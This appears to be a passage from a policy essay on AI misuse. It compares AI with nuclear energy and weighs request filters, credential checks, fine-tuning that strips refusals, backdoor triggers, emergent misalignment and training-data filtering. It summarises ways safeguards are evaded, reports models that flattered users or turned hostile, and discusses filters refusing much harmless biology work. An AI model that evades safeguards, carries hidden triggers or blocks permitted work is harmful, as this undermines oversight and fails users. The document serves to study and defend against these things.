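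Most of the analyses that Hatz reviews also stress the limits of the IAEA as a model. The agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules, software is harder to monitor than uranium, and private companies lead in AI where governments led in nuclear technology. Hiroshima also gave governments a shared idea of the nuclear danger, but they don't agree about the danger of AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025), as Hatz summarises it, instead adapts the Cold War idea that two nuclear powers deter each other because each can destroy the other. Rival states would hold back from a bid for AI dominance because each could sabotage the other's critical AI infrastructure. The proposal needs no inspectorate, but it could restrain only actors that depend on large targets such as data centres, which excludes a criminal using a laptop.

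AI Frontiers rejects the approach for three reasons. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI also has no necessary ingredient that a group of countries could withhold, whereas the nuclear regime is essentially an export cartel. And the value of AI increases gradually with its quality, while even one crude bomb transforms a country's position. The second reason is the strongest, because it would make an AI version of the IAEA unworkable even if everyone agreed on the danger. The first is weaker than it looks, because although AI Frontiers stresses that AI is not a weapon, the IAEA inspects power stations, which are not weapons either.

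AI Frontiers recommends alternatives that include bodies like the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which would suit a technology with many uses better than a cartel would. But such bodies also act before anyone misuses a product. A drug company has to show that its drug is safe before anyone takes it, so rejecting the nuclear comparison doesn't justify leaving developers unregulated.

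Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies ideas such as deterrence, shows which policies are likely to fail, and shows that serious governments once discussed giving up control of a whole technology. This is fair, but it helps people designing policy more than people defending AI. Policy designers can learn from the differences between reactors and models, but each relevant difference weakens the argument that AI is harmless in itself because nuclear physics is.

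### Whether good uses make up for bad ones

People who compare AI to nuclear energy often point out that nuclear physics gave us clean electricity and cancer treatment as well as the bomb. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, answered this argument in a 2021 blog post about "AI for good" projects. She wrote that even if nuclear power stations were perfectly safe and produced no waste, the world would still have to regulate nuclear weapons and do everything it could to avoid nuclear war, because no amount of clean electricity makes a war less destructive. Useful AI likewise doesn't protect people from losing their privacy or from governments that use AI to crush their opponents.

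Bryson added that good applications also have hazardous by-products. A service that entertains or teaches people may collect enough data about them to predict how they will vote, or which of them might join the opposition or expose a scandal. She did not know whether the benefits would outweigh this danger, and noted that many regimes have jailed their opponents without AI.

Bryson's first point is too strong as a general rule for weighing benefits against harms. If we had to either accept a technology with all its uses or give it up entirely, enough good uses could justify some harm. But nuclear policymakers have rarely faced that choice, because safeguards can restrict bombs while leaving power stations running. When controls can separate the uses, the benefits of the good ones don't justify tolerating the harmful ones. Her point therefore applies to AI to the extent that someone can stop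 the harmful uses without losing many of the good ones.

### What each position can take from the comparison

Nuclear history supports the view that users are the danger less than its defenders expect. Governments decide to build bombs, and nuclear policy treats some governments differently from others, which partly supports the view. But if AI is like nuclear energy, the precedent also favours inspecting peaceful users and controlling what suppliers may sell. If AI is too different for such controls to work, the comparison no longer supports the claim that AI is harmless in itself. Defenders can still argue that controls on models will fail because AI differs from nuclear energy, but the nuclear precedent does not support that argument.

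The nuclear record partly supports the view that danger lies in design. A reactor that runs on uranium enriched to 5% leaves its owner further from a bomb than one that runs on uranium enriched to 20%, whatever the owner wants. How a supplier provides the technology also matters. Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's one power reactor and takes it back after use, much as the developer of a closed model keeps the weights. But some dangers, such as the use of plutonium in bombs, remain under every known change to the design.

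Nuclear energy has no close counterpart to the trainer, since uranium has no dispositions and behaves the same in Canada as in India. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to a model trained by its owner to favour one party. But the consultants of 1946 considered the same mines and reactors far less dangerous under an agency answerable to every nation than under competing governments. The Soviet Union did not trust the Americans who offered to set up that agency, and a government that worries about who trains the world's language models has similar reasons to ask who would control the body that supervises those models.

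## Whether good and harmful uses of a general model can be told apart

Nuclear inspectors can learn something about what a country's uranium could be used for by measuring how enriched it is. A request to a language model offers much less to measure. Someone defending a computer network may type the same words, and need the same answer, as someone planning to break into it. People who place the danger with the user can argue that safeguards mostly get in the way of honest users if nothing in or around the model can tell the two apart. But if something can, a developer who leaves it out has made a design choice.

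### An ordinary email and a malicious link

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose principle Ng borrowed, think that a model can rarely tell good uses from harmful ones. They explain why in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. In March, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024) repeated the essay's main comparison: trying to make a model that nobody can misuse is like trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

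Narayanan and Kapoor's first example is phishing. A fraudster wants an employee to open a malicious web page, so he asks a model for an email saying that a project deadline is close and that the details are behind a link. In small tests, they found that language models write persuasive emails of this kind, tailored to one person using public information. The email itself is harmless, and the danger is in the linked page, which the fraudster never shows to the model. To rule out phishing emails, a developer would have to make the model refuse to write emails at all, including for marketing departments. Making refusals harder to bypass would not help, because the fraudster needs no jailbreak.

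Other harmful requests can also look the same as harmless ones. An essay question looks the same whether or not it is somebody's homework. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading content did 50 times as much to discourage vaccination as false content. Most of the questions someone would ask while developing a biological weapon are about synthetic biology in general. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it never helped a bioterrorist.

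They allow a few exceptions where the output is wrong however it is used, such as sexual images of children and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They originally included sexual images of adults made without consent, but withdrew that example when a reader objected that a model cannot know whether the person shown has consented. They still think that refusing to make any nude images is a worthwhile tradeoff, unlike refusing to write any emails.

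This correction weakens the claim in the essay's title. It means a developer can sensibly build a refusal into a model that cannot distinguish good requests from bad ones, provided people lose little when it refuses both.

Narayanan and Kapoor want defences where attackers use a model's output. An email provider, for example, can check a link in a message against a list of known malicious addresses, even though the model that wrote the message never saw the link. Providers have had two decades to improve these checks. Narayanan and Kapoor also want outside experts to investigate what attackers could do with the newest models, because developers have little reason to look hard for abuses they could not then prevent. The findings would give defenders early warning.

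The two have since made this advice part of a wider view of AI. Their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but spread slowly through the economy. They would rather help society withstand misuse than keep capable models out of the wrong hands. In a later essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, they deny that any threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. If they are right, defenders will usually have time to adapt, which they need if the defences are to be outside the model.

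### When the model is the right place to act

Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it. O'Keefe thinks that finding the best place for a measure takes skill and that blanket statements against either approach don't help.

Several readers made related objections in the comments on the newsletter, since renamed AI as Normal Technology. One said the essay conflates two claims: that a model's properties are not enough to ensure safety, and that they cannot make it unsafe. A law teacher pointed out that governments still regulate how safely manufacturers build planes, even though terrorists have used planes as weapons. Others noted that a model might do harm no user had asked for, which email scanners would not address.

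The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that training models to refuse is not useless. Both sides can accept refusals when the text itself is harmful or when people lose little by going without it. The hard cases are requests whose answers would be valuable to an honest user but dangerous in an attacker's hands, and most concern hacking or biology.

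### What a filter costs

Because harmful requests are rare, even a fairly accurate filter can block many more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would stop 95 of the 100 harmful ones and block 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one.

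In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks, then

harmless requests refused per harmful request stopped = *f* × (1 − *p*) ÷ (*c* × *p*).

Catching every harmful request would only reduce the number of harmless requests refused for each harmful one from 105 to 100. Reducing *f*, the share of harmless requests refused, helps much more. So does applying the filter to a narrower field where *p*, the share of requests that are harmful, is higher. If 1 in 100 requests for working attack code is harmful, the same filter refuses about one harmless request for each harmful one.

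Making a filter stricter usually catches more harmful requests, but it also blocks more harmless ones. The table shows three hypothetical filters applied to the same million requests.

| Filter | Harmful requests stopped, out of 100 | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless blocked per harmful stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly blocks 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 105 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly blocks 5% | 99 | 49,995 | 505 |
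| Catches 95%, wrongly blocks 0.15% | 95 | 1,500 | 16 |

The second filter stops four more harmful requests than the first but also blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones, or 10,000 for each additional harmful request stopped. That tradeoff would be absurd for phishing emails, but it might be reasonable for help with a deadly virus.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that whole accounts are easier to judge than single requests because an investigator has much more evidence. Suppose the first filter only flags requests, and a person reviews any account that reaches five flags. A harmless user who makes 100 requests has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 0.3% chance of five or more. Someone who hides ten harmful requests among 100 will almost certainly get at least five flags.

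This calculation assumes that a false flag on one request doesn't make another more likely. But someone who analyses malicious software for a living asks suspicious-looking questions every day, so they are falsely flagged repeatedly. An investigation may also come too late if a single answer is enough to do the harm, and an attacker can spread the work over many accounts.

### Checking who is asking

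Often nothing in a conversation distinguishes an analyst from a criminal. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, objects that existing safeguards infer a user's purpose from the request, which can contain a false story. An attacker can also break a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones. Someone who wants to help a virus escape the immune system might ask which features of its surface human antibodies recognise, as any immunology student might. Removing that knowledge from the model would also deny it to the student.

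Wybitul calls such requests a grey zone and proposes deciding them by who the user is. The developer would sort a model's answers into risk categories and release an answer only if the user had the credentials for its category. There would be two categories at first. Everyday questions and general programming would need no credentials, while advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require proof of a post at a recognised institution. A third party would check the user's work email and ask the institution to confirm the affiliation.

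A user without credentials would get a refusal that explains how to obtain them. If the system was unsure how to categorize an answer, it would give the answer but record it for review. Verified users would get their answers without interruption, and the system would record those too. It would still refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone.

Credentials could greatly reduce the number of harmless requests that the first filter above blocks. If verified professionals make 80% of those requests, letting them through cuts the number from 105 to about 21 for each harmful request stopped. This assumes that no attacker gets verified, but an affiliation doesn't guarantee good intent, as the Tom's Guide headline *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* suggests. The scheme would also exclude capable people without an institution, and Wybitul acknowledges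 that it raises problems of unequal access and privacy.

A system that checks users' credentials still needs a way to identify which answers require the check. A separate filter has to be small to work quickly, and a more capable model may produce text that the filter can't interpret. Wybitul therefore suggests building the sorting into the model through gradient routing. During training, examples from a field such as advanced virology would adjust only one small part of the model, and that part would learn to activate when an answer drew on the field. If it activated, the system would check the user's credentials and stop the answer if they were missing. The design is still theoretical. Gradient routing has worked in smaller models, but Wybitul says that its use in large ones needs testing, and the developer would have to choose the risk categories before training.

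### Anthropic's experiment in 2026

Anthropic has since tried separating both users and requests. In April 2026 it released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyberdefenders and providers of critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. This avoided having to judge each request, but it also denied the model to everyone outside the programme who would have used it harmlessly.

In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public as Claude Fable 5. It separated the requests instead, using filters that passed some of them to a weaker model and telling users when this happened. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any of the company's earlier models.

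The effect was greatest in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Silicon Canals, even routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer went to the weaker model. Narayanan and Kapoor had written two years earlier that certainty would require blanket refusal, and this came close to it. Anthropic could accept this because users still got an answer from a capable model and people who wanted Fable 5 for other work could have it sooner.

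Anthropic also explains why good and harmful uses are so hard to tell apart in biology. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone with bad intentions can present dangerous work as research of this kind.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that its biology filter learns from, with advice from inside and outside experts, and retrained it. In the company's tests, the new filter sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. If a filter makes 85% fewer false alarms and still catches as many harmful requests, the improvement is like moving from the first row of the table to the third. But Anthropic says only that the new filter still "generally" responds to harmful and dual-use research requests, and gives no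 figure for how many it misses. Most of the gain came from everyday health and classroom questions, which are the easiest to recognise as harmless. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology and drug development.

Anthropic released the successor model, Fable 5.1, on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that ordinary users may now use the model to find flaws in software but not to write code that exploits them. Partly because of this change, programmers can expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filters. Every defender has to find a flaw to repair it, while fewer need a working attack, so this rule allows a good deal of legitimate work. But an attacker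 also benefits from knowing where the flaw is, and can look for another way to exploit it.

Professionals who need more can apply to one of two verification programmes, which resemble Wybitul's proposal. Life scientists who qualify get Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with safeguards designed for professional research. The hacking safeguards stay in place, so a dishonest biologist would not also gain help with hacking. Only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1 at launch.

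Separating users requires knowing who they are. When the US government barred foreign nationals from both models on 12 June, Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The order followed a report in which Amazon researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic found that weaker models could do what the report described, but still trained a new filter that now blocks the method more than 99% of the time. The filter also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Public access returned on 1 July.

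Whoever runs such a filter also decides what it is for. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists some work on building advanced AI, such as designing specialised chips, among the requests that go to a weaker model. The company has said that copying a model's abilities could spread them without safeguards, which is a reasonable concern when people try to extract answers to train a rival model. But a company that can use a filter to tell attackers from defenders can also use it to tell competitors from customers. Even if the company wrote the rules in good faith, people who place the danger with the trainer would still want someone outside the company to examine them.

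### Users who can go elsewhere

All these controls work only if the model stays on servers run by the company or its partners. The internet-security specialist Eric Rescorla (2026) concludes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a working draft from July, that it is "not practical to prevent model misuse by sophisticated users".

Rescorla considers safeguards on hosted models modestly effective and sees developers and attackers in a continuing arms race. The larger problem is open-weight models, which attackers can run without those safeguards. Rescorla thinks controls on closed models can at best force well-funded attackers to use their own computers and accept slightly worse results.

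Rescorla's recommendations, which are close to those of Narayanan and Kapoor, differ by type of harm. Governments can restrict the ingredients of chemical and biological weapons and watch for suspicious orders. To counter faked recordings, publishers can attach cryptographic proof of origin to genuine ones. Rescorla does want the big AI and social media platforms to enforce rules against sexual images made without consent, since that would make the images harder to produce and could greatly reduce their number. Such rules can be worth having even if they are imperfect, when most of the people they stop are unsophisticated.

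Defences outside the model have weaknesses too, and these are clearest in hacking. Rescorla expects attackers to find many software flaws before anyone repairs them, because both sides have similar tools and repairs take time to reach users. Email scanners are a mature defence, but a hospital running old software may have nothing comparable. Narayanan and Kapoor judged in 2024 that open models added little risk in finding software flaws, but models have since become better at this work.

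Restricted release can help here even if it cannot keep the ability from attackers permanently, as long as the selected users get it early enough to make repairs. Rescorla reports that the browser maker Mozilla, which had early access to Mythos, used it to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, but warns against taking this as typical because most organisations will not get a head start over their attackers. That is a good argument for giving more organisations a head start.

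Anthropic also aims for less than perfect separation. When it launched Fable 5, it said that ruling out jailbreaks that unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour is probably impossible, and that it wants to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them widely. As Morrow's argument about costs predicts, the extra effort will deter some people and not others, so Rescorla could still be right about a government's hackers.

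### Evidence that separation works

There is more published evidence on how often filters interrupt users than on how much harm they prevent. Anthropic reports how often its filters act and how much the interruptions have fallen. For harmful requests that the filters miss, it relies mainly on attempts to break the safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours of testing before the launch of Fable 5, outside participants found no universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. In another test, the filters kept the model from making any progress on hacking tasks, but nobody in that test was trying to evade them. These results are encouraging for requests that the filters detect, but they don't show how much an attacker could achieve with a series of questions that each look innocent.

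Researchers could test the basic claim without building a filter. They could collect real requests from defenders and known attackers, match them by subject, and ask experienced security staff to say which came from whom. If the experts did no better than chance with the text alone, a better filter for single requests would be unlikely to help. If they did much better once they saw the whole account or the user's employer, that would show which information helps tell attackers from defenders.

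A trial of complete tasks would be even more informative. Three groups of similar skill could attempt safe stand-ins for harmful projects, one with the filtered model, one with the weaker model that takes over when the filter acts, and one with the unfiltered model. If the group with the filtered model did no better than the group with the weaker one, the filter would be blocking access to the stronger model's extra ability, even for people who split up their questions. A second trial would need to test honest professionals, because a filter could pass the first by blocking everything. The filter separates good uses from harmful ones if it passes the first trial and professionals can do nearly as much with the filtered model, or with the version they get after verification, as with the unfiltered one.

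Trials cannot show what happens after a refusal in the real world. To learn that, developers would have to publish how many accounts they close for misuse, how many of those belonged to verified users, and how often a closure later proved to be a mistake. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor complained that developers revealed too little for anyone to judge how well their monitoring worked. Investigators of actual attacks could also report which model the attacker used. If they keep finding that people turned away by one company then used an open-weight model, the company has separated good uses from harmful ones only on its own servers.

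## Whether trained safety survives further training

A language model can become more dangerous after release even if its users stay the same, because someone may train it further. Companies routinely do this for harmless reasons. A law firm might want a model that drafts contracts in its own style, and a school might want one that explains algebra patiently. Neither wants to change what the model refuses to do, but fine-tuning also adjusts the weights that produce the refusals.

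### Harmless fine-tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether those refusals persist after fine-tuning in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small version of Meta's Llama 2. They gave both models 330 harmful requests, before and after fine-tuning them on a popular public collection of everyday instructions and answers. The requests covered 11 kinds of use that the companies prohibited, such as fraud and malware, with 30 requests for each. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the answers rated 5, the most harmful.

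Before the fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer to 18 of the 330 requests (5.5%). Afterward, it did so for 105 (31.8%). The number for Llama 2 rose from 1 to 53. Fine-tuning on a second collection of everyday instructions had a similar effect, and so did teaching Llama 2 to answer questions about pictures.

Qi and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. New training may overwrite the effects of earlier training, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that a model trained only on helpful answers drifts away from refusing. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, so a company that checks its customised model on only a few subjects could miss the problem.

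Adding examples of refusals to the everyday training data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to between 20% and 22%, still well above the original 5.5%. Quadrupling the number of refusals brought no further improvement.

The researchers also removed the refusals on purpose. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of harmful examples cost less than a dollar and raised its rate of harmful responses from under 2% to about 90%. The developers had used thousands or millions of examples to make the models safe.

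These models are now old, and we can learn little about current ones from the exact figures. The experiment still shows that the user alone cannot explain the danger, because the researchers made the same requests each time and changed only the model. A defender of the neutral-tool view can correctly point out that a harmful answer in this experiment still required a harmful request. But how often the person making such a request got help depended on someone else's decision to train the model further, and that person may have wanted only a better chatbot for a school.

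### When anyone can retrain the model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Many users have neither the skill nor any reason to remove them, so the report is concerned with highly motivated attackers. It adds that an attacker may be able to find weaknesses in closed models by studying a similar open-weight model, and that developers would be more likely to notice someone studying the closed models directly.

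In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make removing them burdensome, much as denaturing could at best delay a bomb-maker.

People already remove models' safeguards on a large scale. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

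A developer who discovers a fault in a closed model can withdraw it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released later that year. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month.

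*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists the erosion of safeguards through harmless fine-tuning as a risk of accidents, separate from misuse. The framework is joint guidance from Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. If the original developer fixes a fault, the fix reaches only the downstream companies that choose to install it. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers of open-weight models to take precautions at a lower level of dangerous ability than developers of closed ones.

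The largest open-weight models need so much computing power that only well-resourced groups can retrain or even run them, which is somewhat reassuring. But an altered model is as easy to copy as the original, so one such group could retrain a model for everyone else who has the hardware to run it.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that closed models have this weakness too. Qi and colleagues retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through a service that OpenAI sold to customers. Most commercial developers offer a similar service, so restricting the release of weights does not prevent this kind of retraining.

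The objection is correct but incomplete. A company that sells fine-tuning can inspect a customer's data, test the resulting model and shut it down, which the publisher of an open-weight model cannot do. These options help only if the company uses them well. In 2023, OpenAI's checks did not stop the harmful training data. Testing can fail too. Qi and colleagues produced a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of the test requests, but to 63.3% when the requests included a secret phrase.

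### Building the worst version first

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can estimate how dangerous others could make it by fine-tuning it for dangerous abilities. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the company's gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, then compared them with other models. The fine-tuned versions performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its own threshold for high risk in both fields. They concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological ability available from open-weight models but would not advance it substantially. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

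This was a better test than asking the finished model for dangerous help and counting its refusals, because it measured what a determined attacker could get. But OpenAI had an interest in the result, and it could test only the methods it knew in 2025, while the weights will be available to people with better ones.

Comparing a new model with existing open-weight models measures its marginal risk. This is the right measure for a single release, but it misses how small increases add up, because every release raises the baseline for the next. If each new model is only 5% more capable than the last, 15 releases double the ability that anyone can download.

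### Hostility that nobody requested

A model with weakened refusals is more willing to do what its users ask, but further training can also make a model hostile without any user asking for it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models trained on the narrow task of writing code with security flaws became hostile on subjects unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

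*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from the loss of refusals. Weakened refusals matter only when someone makes a harmful request, whereas emergent misalignment can affect answers to a much wider range of prompts. Researchers have reproduced it in models of different families and sizes and with several fine-tuning methods, including one that changes very little of the model.

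A model that gives bad answers after fine-tuning may have given them before, or may have become less coherent. The researchers therefore compare each model with its own earlier version on eight kinds of bad behaviour, and with a model that received matching harmless training. They also track ability, coherence and refusals separately.

One explanation is that narrow training on bad code makes a model write more like the unpleasant people whose text it saw in pre-training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a pattern in a model's internal activity that seems to correspond to a character of this kind. Blocking the pattern throughout the narrow training reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the pattern to a model that had received no bad training also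 produced misaligned answers.

This is good evidence that the narrow training drew on something already present in the model they studied. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment was broad but uneven, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helped predict how badly it would later answer particular questions. So the outcome depends on the earlier developer's work as well as the fine-tuner's.

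Other results suggest that the effect is fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers produced misalignment with narrow training, as earlier teams had, but found that it depended heavily on seemingly minor features of the data. At first, a few examples of good behaviour appeared to cure it almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned, repair them and make them misaligned again.

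Nobody can yet predict which harmless-looking training data will have this effect, or how long it will last. This is a practical problem for companies that customise models. A company that trains a programming assistant on bad code is responsible for the bad code, but it would have had little reason to check whether the assistant had also become hostile in conversations about other subjects.

### Removing the ability itself

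Refusals are easy to undo because, as the mathematics of RLHF predicts, safety fine-tuning makes harmful answers rare but leaves the model able to give them. A safeguard that removed this ability would be more durable.

Developers can try to remove a dangerous ability after training, with methods known as unlearning. The results so far are poor. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026), researchers tried to find where a model stores a dangerous ability and then edit that part. Across four experiments, this gave no clear advantage over untargeted edits. They conclude that unlearning after training "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

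In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of language models from the start. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on all of the text, and for the others they first removed documents related to biological weapons.

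The filter had two stages. First, a program searched each document for terms typical of research on dangerous subjects, and let through any document with fewer than two of them. This cleared more than 90% of the documents with very little computation. A small language model could then check whether the rest were really about those subjects. The strictest version skipped this second stage and removed every document the first had caught, about 8% of the pre-training documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for the training itself.

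To find out what the models had lost, the researchers used an existing test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need, such as how scientists study and modify viruses. They found that a model could score 46% by always picking the longest answer, while random guessing would score 25%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

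O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss in the filtered models on tests of common sense, reading, and school and university subjects outside biology. These tests don't measure how much useful biology the models lost, and the researchers acknowledge that they deliberately removed too much rather than too little.

The filtered models resisted being taught the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning also made no difference to the filtered models, although it quickly disabled a leading method of suppressing knowledge after training.

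Compared with the original training, this was a small attack:

305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.00055, or about 0.055%.

The attackers used one token for every 1,800 in the original training. The result therefore shows that a filtered model does not recover its lost knowledge after brief retraining, unlike a model trained to refuse. The filtered model might still learn the subject with more retraining.

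O'Brien and colleagues also argue that anyone who can run a hundred steps of retraining can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training material would be harder to get. The test and related documents they used cost their makers more than $200,000 and contain only a fairly harmless substitute for real weapons knowledge. Nobody has established how much real material an attacker would need.

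Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it about as well as the unfiltered one did. Methods that suppress knowledge after training helped with this, so the two approaches work better together, but no combination withstood retraining and supplied documents at once. An attacker who has to find the documents first gets less help from the model and might have read them without it.

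In a closed model, this weakness could be useful. The developer could keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights and store it in a separate database, which the model would access only for trusted users. The database would give Wybitul's system of credentials a clear boundary to enforce.

### Knowledge and behaviour

Filtering does not work for every kind of harm. Other researchers have removed toxic text from the training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to provoke than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference lies in what the model has to learn. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in relatively few documents, so a filter can remove nearly every mention of it. Rudeness, or willingness to go along with a bad request, does not depend on any particular fact, and a model may need some familiarity with bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

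If they are right, developers can make a model durably ignorant but have no comparable way to make it durably well behaved. Trainers could also abuse this durability. A massacre is a precise historical fact too, so a government that filtered every account of it from the training data could produce a model whose ignorance outlasts later attempts at correction. Users could still give the model a document about the massacre, but only if they knew to look for one.

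The evidence on filtering is also mixed. Casper and colleagues note that Wallace and colleagues found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish how much they filtered or how, so it is hard to explain why some attempts work and others fail. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and had not been trained as chatbots. Multiple-choice questions also cannot show whether someone could use a model to carry out a real project.

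### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI applied a related idea to a much larger model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. To test the effect, the company then asked both this model and a version trained without the cuts to write code that exploited real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux operating system.

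The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%. The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but prevented only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Moonshot reported that an open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker deterred by the cuts could already download a slightly better model.

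This result is not directly comparable to that of *Deep Ignorance*, though it looks much worse. O'Brien and colleagues filtered all of their models' training data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of K3, so it started with K3's existing capabilities. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot removed security material from two later stages, the general mid-training data and the reinforcement learning tasks. The measurements differ too, since *Deep Ignorance* tested whether lost knowledge stays lost when somebody tries to restore it, while Moonshot's comparison covers only how much ability the cuts removed.

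How well filtering works also depends on the subject. Maier explains that Moonshot did not set out to teach its model hacking, and that the skill grew as the model received more training on programming in general. Understanding how a program works helps someone see how it breaks. Casper and colleagues list as an unsolved problem whether filtering can limit an ability so closely tied to a useful one. A developer might be unable to remove much more of a model's hacking skill without making it a worse programmer.

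Moonshot justified the release much as OpenAI had justified gpt-oss, saying that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open access would help defenders check old software. In December, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reported that the two models did about equally well at attacking three new simulated computer networks, although neither completed the institute's hardest one. So five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to a small group, anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability, even though Moonshot had tried to reduce that ability.

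### Which version, and who can change it

These findings make it hard to give one verdict on "the technology". The Llama 2 model that Meta released gave the most harmful kind of answer to 1 of 330 requests. After some everyday fine-tuning, the same model did so for 53 of them. People could therefore cite Llama 2 as evidence that language models are safe tools or that they are dangerous, depending on which version they chose.

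A useful verdict has to name the version and the people who can still alter it.

| Version | Who can retrain it | What the original developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model without customer fine-tuning | The developer | Retrain or withdraw it |
| Closed model with customer fine-tuning | The developer, and customers through its service | Inspect the training data, test the result, withdraw it |
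| Open-weight model | Anyone with enough hardware | Publish a repaired version, which nobody has to install |
| Open-weight model with filtered pre-training | Anyone with enough hardware, but restoring the missing knowledge also takes suitable data | Publish a repaired version, which nobody has to install |

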